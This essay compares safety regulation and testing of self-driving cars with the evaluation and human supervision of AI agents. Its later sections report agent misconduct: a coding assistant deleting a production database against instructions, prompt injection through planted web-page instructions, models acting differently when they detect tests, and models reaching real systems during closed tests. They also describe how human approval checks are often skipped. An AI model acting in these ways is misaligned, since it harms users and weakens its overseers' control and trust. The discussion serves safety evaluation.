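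A car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver, but nobody has fully defined that phrase in numbers. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe one method in which expert assessors rate human drivers and researchers then look for the ranges within which good drivers stay. Its developers have demonstrated it only for keeping a distance from the car ahead on a highway. Extending it to every scenario, and to driving habits across Europe, would take much more work.

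### What the forum adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which sets international vehicle standards under the UN Economic Commission for Europe, adopted these ideas as law and as a model for law. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, it held two votes on identical sets of requirements because two treaties with different members govern vehicle rules.

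The first vote created UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 agreement whose 62 parties include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. More than half of the parties took part, and the vote was unanimous. The regulation binds the countries that apply it. They recognise one another's approvals, so a maker with approval in one can sell the car in the others without further checks. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, expected the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

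The second vote created a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement. Thirteen parties voted for it, including the United States, China and Canada, which do not belong to the first agreement. The regulation is a non-binding template and provides no mutual recognition, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each party should start the process of adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that finds it cannot do so need only notify the forum in writing and give its reasons.

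Both texts cover Level 3 and above. The maker must run an audited safety management system, test the cars in simulation, on a track and on the road, and submit a safety case. Once the cars are in use, the maker must monitor them, store safety data and report serious events. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that Japan's representative said at the forum's March session that the drafts relied more on these duties than on strict test methods with pass marks.

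That choice suits a technology that differs so much between companies. A fixed test would soon be out of date, and makers could tune their cars to pass it. But two authorities may read the same safety case differently, and under mutual recognition a car approved by the more lenient one could be sold in every participating market. The forum's experts are writing guidance to make authorities' readings more consistent. They were still restructuring it in 2026, with a new version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

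Basic definitions were still unsettled shortly before the vote. In May an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Others asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the question until July. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

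China's mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July and will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The industry ministry says the standard keeps the UN's combination of methods but adds uniform test scenarios and more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Beijing Daily's *全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). Uniform scenarios let officials compare makers directly, which a collection of safety cases does not. They also bring back the risk that makers will optimise their systems for the test, although that matters less when the test is only one part of the approval.

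### Who tests, who sees the evidence and who can stop a fleet

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide whether those vehicles may operate, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). Mcity's directors have proposed a driving test that would change this, but Congress has not adopted it.

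| | United States | China | Countries applying UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The company | The company, with official assessments before road trials; uniform national scenarios from July 2027 | The company, with audits and checks by the approval authority |
| Who sees the evidence | No federal agency has to see it before sale; California receives a description of the safety case | The city or ministry that grants permission | The approval authority, which reviews the safety case |
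| Who can stop a fleet | States, by suspending permits where they require them; NHTSA, through recalls | City authorities, and ministries for new permits nationwide | National authorities; the UN has no power to do so |

The Chinese authorities can act on the widest scale. California's order in November 2026 removed one company's driverless cars from one kind of road, while China's April freeze held back every robotaxi company because of a failure at Baidu. The freeze was hard on Baidu's competitors, although it did not ground the cars they already had. There was a case for including them, because their fleets may depend on remote computers as Baidu's does, and officials could not know until they had checked.

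China does worse at publishing what went wrong. On 2 April Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish its findings, but five months later Baidu's service was running again without a public explanation from the company. By contrast, the engineering analysis of the Cruise crash was public within four months, and Waymo's recall report described the failures its software update was meant to correct. Other operators can't easily check their own systems for the fault that stopped the Wuhan cars if they don't know what it was.

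Under the UN rules, an official sees the evidence earlier than under the American system, but may keep it confidential. Approval for sale does not include permission to run a taxi service, which remains subject to national and local law. Much will depend on monitoring, because the software will keep changing after approval.

The UN rules may affect American companies through exports. A company that wants to sell a driverless car in Europe or Japan will have to prepare a full safety case for an official there, so Covington's lawyers expect some companies to align with the rules early. NHTSA could then ask for the same safety case at little extra cost to the company, though it would need a new federal rule to make every developer submit one.

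## What car testing shows about evaluating AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with software tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending email. Its developers, like a robotaxi company, have to decide when to let the system work without a person checking it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, drew an early comparison but stressed that a self-driving car can kill someone, while a language model may produce nonsense. That contrast is weaker now that language models act as well as write. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant that deleted a production database against its instructions.

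### How the parts correspond

Several authors have applied parts of car testing to AI. Pan and colleagues adjusted for mileage in their regression on California's disengagement reports, and they propose measuring an AI agent's exposure in task-hours or tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file). Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) extends the operational design domain to AI systems in general. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from an isolated trial to real work, much as aviation authorities certify a system before it enters service. The table's counterparts for the safety driver and the disengagement are inferences from how the two kinds of testing work.

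| Car testing | AI agents | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems | Engineers can copy and reset a sandbox cheaply, but may not notice a gap in its isolation |
| Safety driver | A person who approves the agent's actions or watches it work | An agent can wait for approval, while a car keeps moving |
| Disengagement | An interruption, or a refusal to approve an action | People also interrupt because the agent is slow or they have changed their minds |
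| Operational design domain | The tasks, users, data and tools for which the agent is designed | Permissions restrict which tools an agent can use, but not what it uses them for |
| Miles | Tool calls or task-hours | One tool call may read a file and the next may delete a database |

In principle, requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions is a stronger safeguard than putting a safety driver in a car. In Tempe, the car kept going unless Vasquez, the safety driver, intervened, and she had only seconds to do so. An agent that needs approval doesn't act until someone gives it, and that person can take as long as necessary. This advantage shrinks if people approve requests without reading them.

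### Failure, envelope and evidence

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers (the "operational envelope") and documented evidence. They want engineers to write all this down before giving a system more autonomy.

An agent that issues refunds for an online shop, for example, fails if it pays the wrong amount. Pan and colleagues' approach also counts unacceptable methods as failures, so the agent fails if it opens another customer's records while issuing a correct refund. Passing a doubtful request to a person counts as a success. The envelope might be refunds of up to $100 on orders from the past 90 days, using one payment system and one customer database. The evidence has to come from that exact configuration.

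The engineers then list the ways the system could fail, with the likely cause, the warning signs and a control for each. This method is called failure modes and effects analysis. Pan and colleagues sort the failures into four levels:

- a component gives a wrong output;
- the agent's working loop goes wrong, for instance by skipping a check or retrying endlessly;
- the agent does something it had no authority to do;
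- errors spread through a network of agents, or nobody oversees it properly.

A system can fail even when every part seems to work. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

An agent's engineers test it mainly under conditions likely to cause trouble, such as reworded instructions, broken tools and misleading documents. Mcity's engineers similarly make simulated traffic more dangerous. Once the agent is in use, a separate control that it cannot disable checks every action with an outside effect. The agent's engineers log each failure's severity and the amount of use over which it occurred, along with the software version, tools, memory, permissions and any human intervention. They compare the failure rate before and after each repair, and block irreversible actions until the controls have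 worked reliably in use.

The standard should also be higher for agents that act with more autonomy, according to Rabanser and colleagues. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but it is unacceptable if nobody does.

Khlaaf objects to parts of this approach. Failure modes and effects analysis came from hardware, where engineers can measure how often components break at random. Software failures are systematic, because a design fault produces the same error whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Khlaaf argues that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and distracts engineers from the design faults behind them.

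The objection is a good reason not to treat an agent's failure rate as a fixed property. But the conditions that trigger a fault may still occur more or less at random. Uber's failure to allow for jaywalkers was a design fault, but how often it mattered depended on how often the cars encountered jaywalkers. A failure rate can therefore be meaningful for a given mix of tasks, though it can't replace finding and fixing the fault, which Pan and colleagues' programme also requires.

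### Why incident lists give no rates

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) is named after "YOLO mode", a setting that lets an agent act without asking. It examined 290 reports concerning agents and file systems, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

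Designers can use these reports to improve approval requests, but not to work out whether automatic approval is riskier, because the reports leave out the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the 290 were a fair sample of all failures, and the 80 came from sessions with automatic approval. Those sessions failed about 3.4 times as often as the others if they made up 10% of all sessions, but only about 0.4 times as often if they made up half.

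Pan and colleagues also conclude that registries of agent incidents help engineers find similar cases but cannot provide a failure rate. They know of no public field record that links agents' failures to exposure and operating conditions.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* extends its criticism of car data to other deployed systems, including autonomous agents. It proposes an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator first states the claim to be tested, then specifies the outcome, exposure, conditions and comparison it requires. Developers have to plan this before deployment because they may be unable to reconstruct exposure they never logged. They also hold most of the data, as Tesla does with its mileage, so outsiders need some way to check their calculations. The proposal is conceptual, and how well it transfers from cars to agents remains to be tested.

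### How often people approve and interrupt agents

The most detailed public figures on supervision come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic analysed the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

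Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to beginners checking each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this plausible explanation is right, experienced users act more like safety drivers than beginners do.

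Like disengagements, interruptions happen for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate. The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like California's disengagement reports, agent logs should show whether the system or a person initiated each stop.

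Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Robotaxi companies generally do the reverse, bringing back the safety driver for harder conditions. Anthropic could not see whether its customers reviewed the work later, so there may be more oversight than it measured.

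People who supervise an agent may not pay close attention to what it does. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

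A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, but the decline fits the research on vigilance in drivers.

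The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to justify a new default, "auto mode", in which software rather than the user reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. People would have caught about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the software's.

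Surveys also suggest that approval of agents' actions is a weak point. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Reviewing the code later is not a substitute, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. This may be because heavy users both hear of more incidents and automate more, but the survey cannot establish the cause.

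For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue. They also want permission systems to distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. Having users write rules in advance may not solve the problem. In an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and users' rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it.

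### Better agents or less attentive people

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session. The agent may have needed less correction, or the staff may have noticed fewer of its mistakes.

Suppose the agent made six mistakes per session in August and people caught 90% of them, which gives 5.4 interventions, and that interventions fell to 3.3 per session in December. If people still caught 90% of mistakes in December, the agent was making about 3.7 per session, and the number that slipped through had fallen from 0.6 to about 0.4. But if the agent still made six mistakes and people caught only 55%, 2.7 slipped through, more than seven times as many with the same number of interventions.

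The agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the agent probably did improve. But a higher success rate does not rule out more harmful side effects, since an agent can finish a task and delete something important along the way.

A developer can separate the two explanations by measuring supervisors' attention directly, as the experiment with the dangerous commands did. If supervisors catch 60% of planted mistakes and stop six real ones in 1,000 tasks, the agent probably made about ten, provided that the planted mistakes are about as easy to spot as real ones. Developers can run this test safely because a permission request can show a dangerous command without running it, whereas car companies cannot stage hazards for safety drivers in live traffic. A second person can also check a random sample of finished sessions, including those in which nobody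 intervened.

Simulating what would have happened without human intervention should also be easier for many agents than for cars. If a person stops an agent that is editing files, engineers can copy the files into a sandbox and let the agent continue there. The copied files behave like the originals, which may not be true of a simulated cyclist. This advantage disappears when the task involves customers, colleagues or outside services, because engineers would have to model their reactions.

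### What 3,000 clean tasks can show

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 supervised tasks without attempting a harmful act. The zero-event formula that RAND applied to road deaths puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of such attempts at about 3 divided by 3,000, or 1 in 1,000 tasks. An agent given 10,000 tasks a day could therefore still attempt ten harmful acts daily.

Even that limit assumes that someone noticed every harmful act. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did, a clean record puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1 in 136.

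The result also applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. If the developer replaced the model halfway through, the current version has completed only 1,500 tasks without a failure, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 500. Combining the two halves would require evidence that the change did not affect safety.

The mix of tasks matters as much as the number. If an agent completed 3,000 tasks without failure, but 2,900 were routine edits and only 100 involved a live database, the upper limit on its failure rate for database work is about 3 in 100. Running 30 tasks 100 times each could also produce 3,000 successes, but they would provide little evidence about other tasks. Some repetition is still useful. Rabanser and colleagues ran each test task five times and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another, even with the adjustable randomness in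 their output turned off where possible.

The severity of failures needs to be assessed separately from their frequency, because a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be acceptable for misfiling a document but not for deleting a database. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good average behaviour doesn't hide rare catastrophic failures.

### Where the comparison strains

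Researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers, but they have no agreed human benchmark for the work AI agents do, such as how many files competent office workers wrongly delete per 1,000 tasks.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, puts cars and software agents on one scale in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). An AI system's time horizon is how long a person needs to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. For Tesla's supervised driving, METR took the average distance between disengagements from a volunteer website, converted it to time at 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways, and multiplied by the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69). In July 2025 it estimated that Tesla's horizon was doubling about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months for software and reasoning tasks. METR warned that owners may use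 the system only where they expect it to work well, and added that Waymo was probably far ahead.

This scale is much better suited to comparing capability than to measuring safety. If a system fails at random once every ten hours on average, its 50% horizon is 6.9 hours, but its chance of running without a failure stays at or above 99.9% for only 36 seconds. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human baseline is closer to a new employee or outside contractor than to someone who knows the job, and most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

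Agents' tasks are also more open-ended than driving. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every possible use, and recommends a separate assessment for each application. Aviation authorities likewise certify each aircraft design separately. The shop's refund agent could pass such an assessment, but a general assistant with access to someone's email, files and bank account is much harder to define. Permissions may also allow far more than they seem to. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had set standing permissions for shell commands. Most of these rules let it run any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can run almost any command.

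Frequent updates make test results go out of date faster for agents than for cars. Pan and colleagues want developers to retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or policy changes, which is stricter than California's mileage rule. Retesting is quicker for agents, since a developer can run thousands of sandbox tasks overnight. It is necessary because a more capable version is not always more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found only small gains in overall reliability despite large gains in accuracy, though the newest models broke fewer safety rules. The study used two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, so other agents may behave differently.

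Adversaries are a bigger problem for agents than for cars. Most drivers and pedestrians try to avoid a crash, but someone may put instructions in a web page or document hoping an agent will follow them. The limit of 1 in 1,000 does not protect against this, because an attacker can look for the rare input that works and use it repeatedly. Developers need to test agents with deliberate attacks as well as record how they perform in ordinary use, and should keep the two sets of results separate.

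Some AI models can detect signs that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, which cars do not normally do. A model's behaviour in a sandbox may therefore not match its behaviour in real use. A model can also wrongly treat real systems as part of a test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its models had reached real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be closed.

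When Anthropic tried to reproduce such behaviour in simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. The company was therefore cautious about applying the results to real situations, and it says that building tests representative of a model's behaviour in actual use is an open research problem. This makes the supervised stage on real work even harder to replace for agents than for cars, although its results depend on how attentive the supervisors are.
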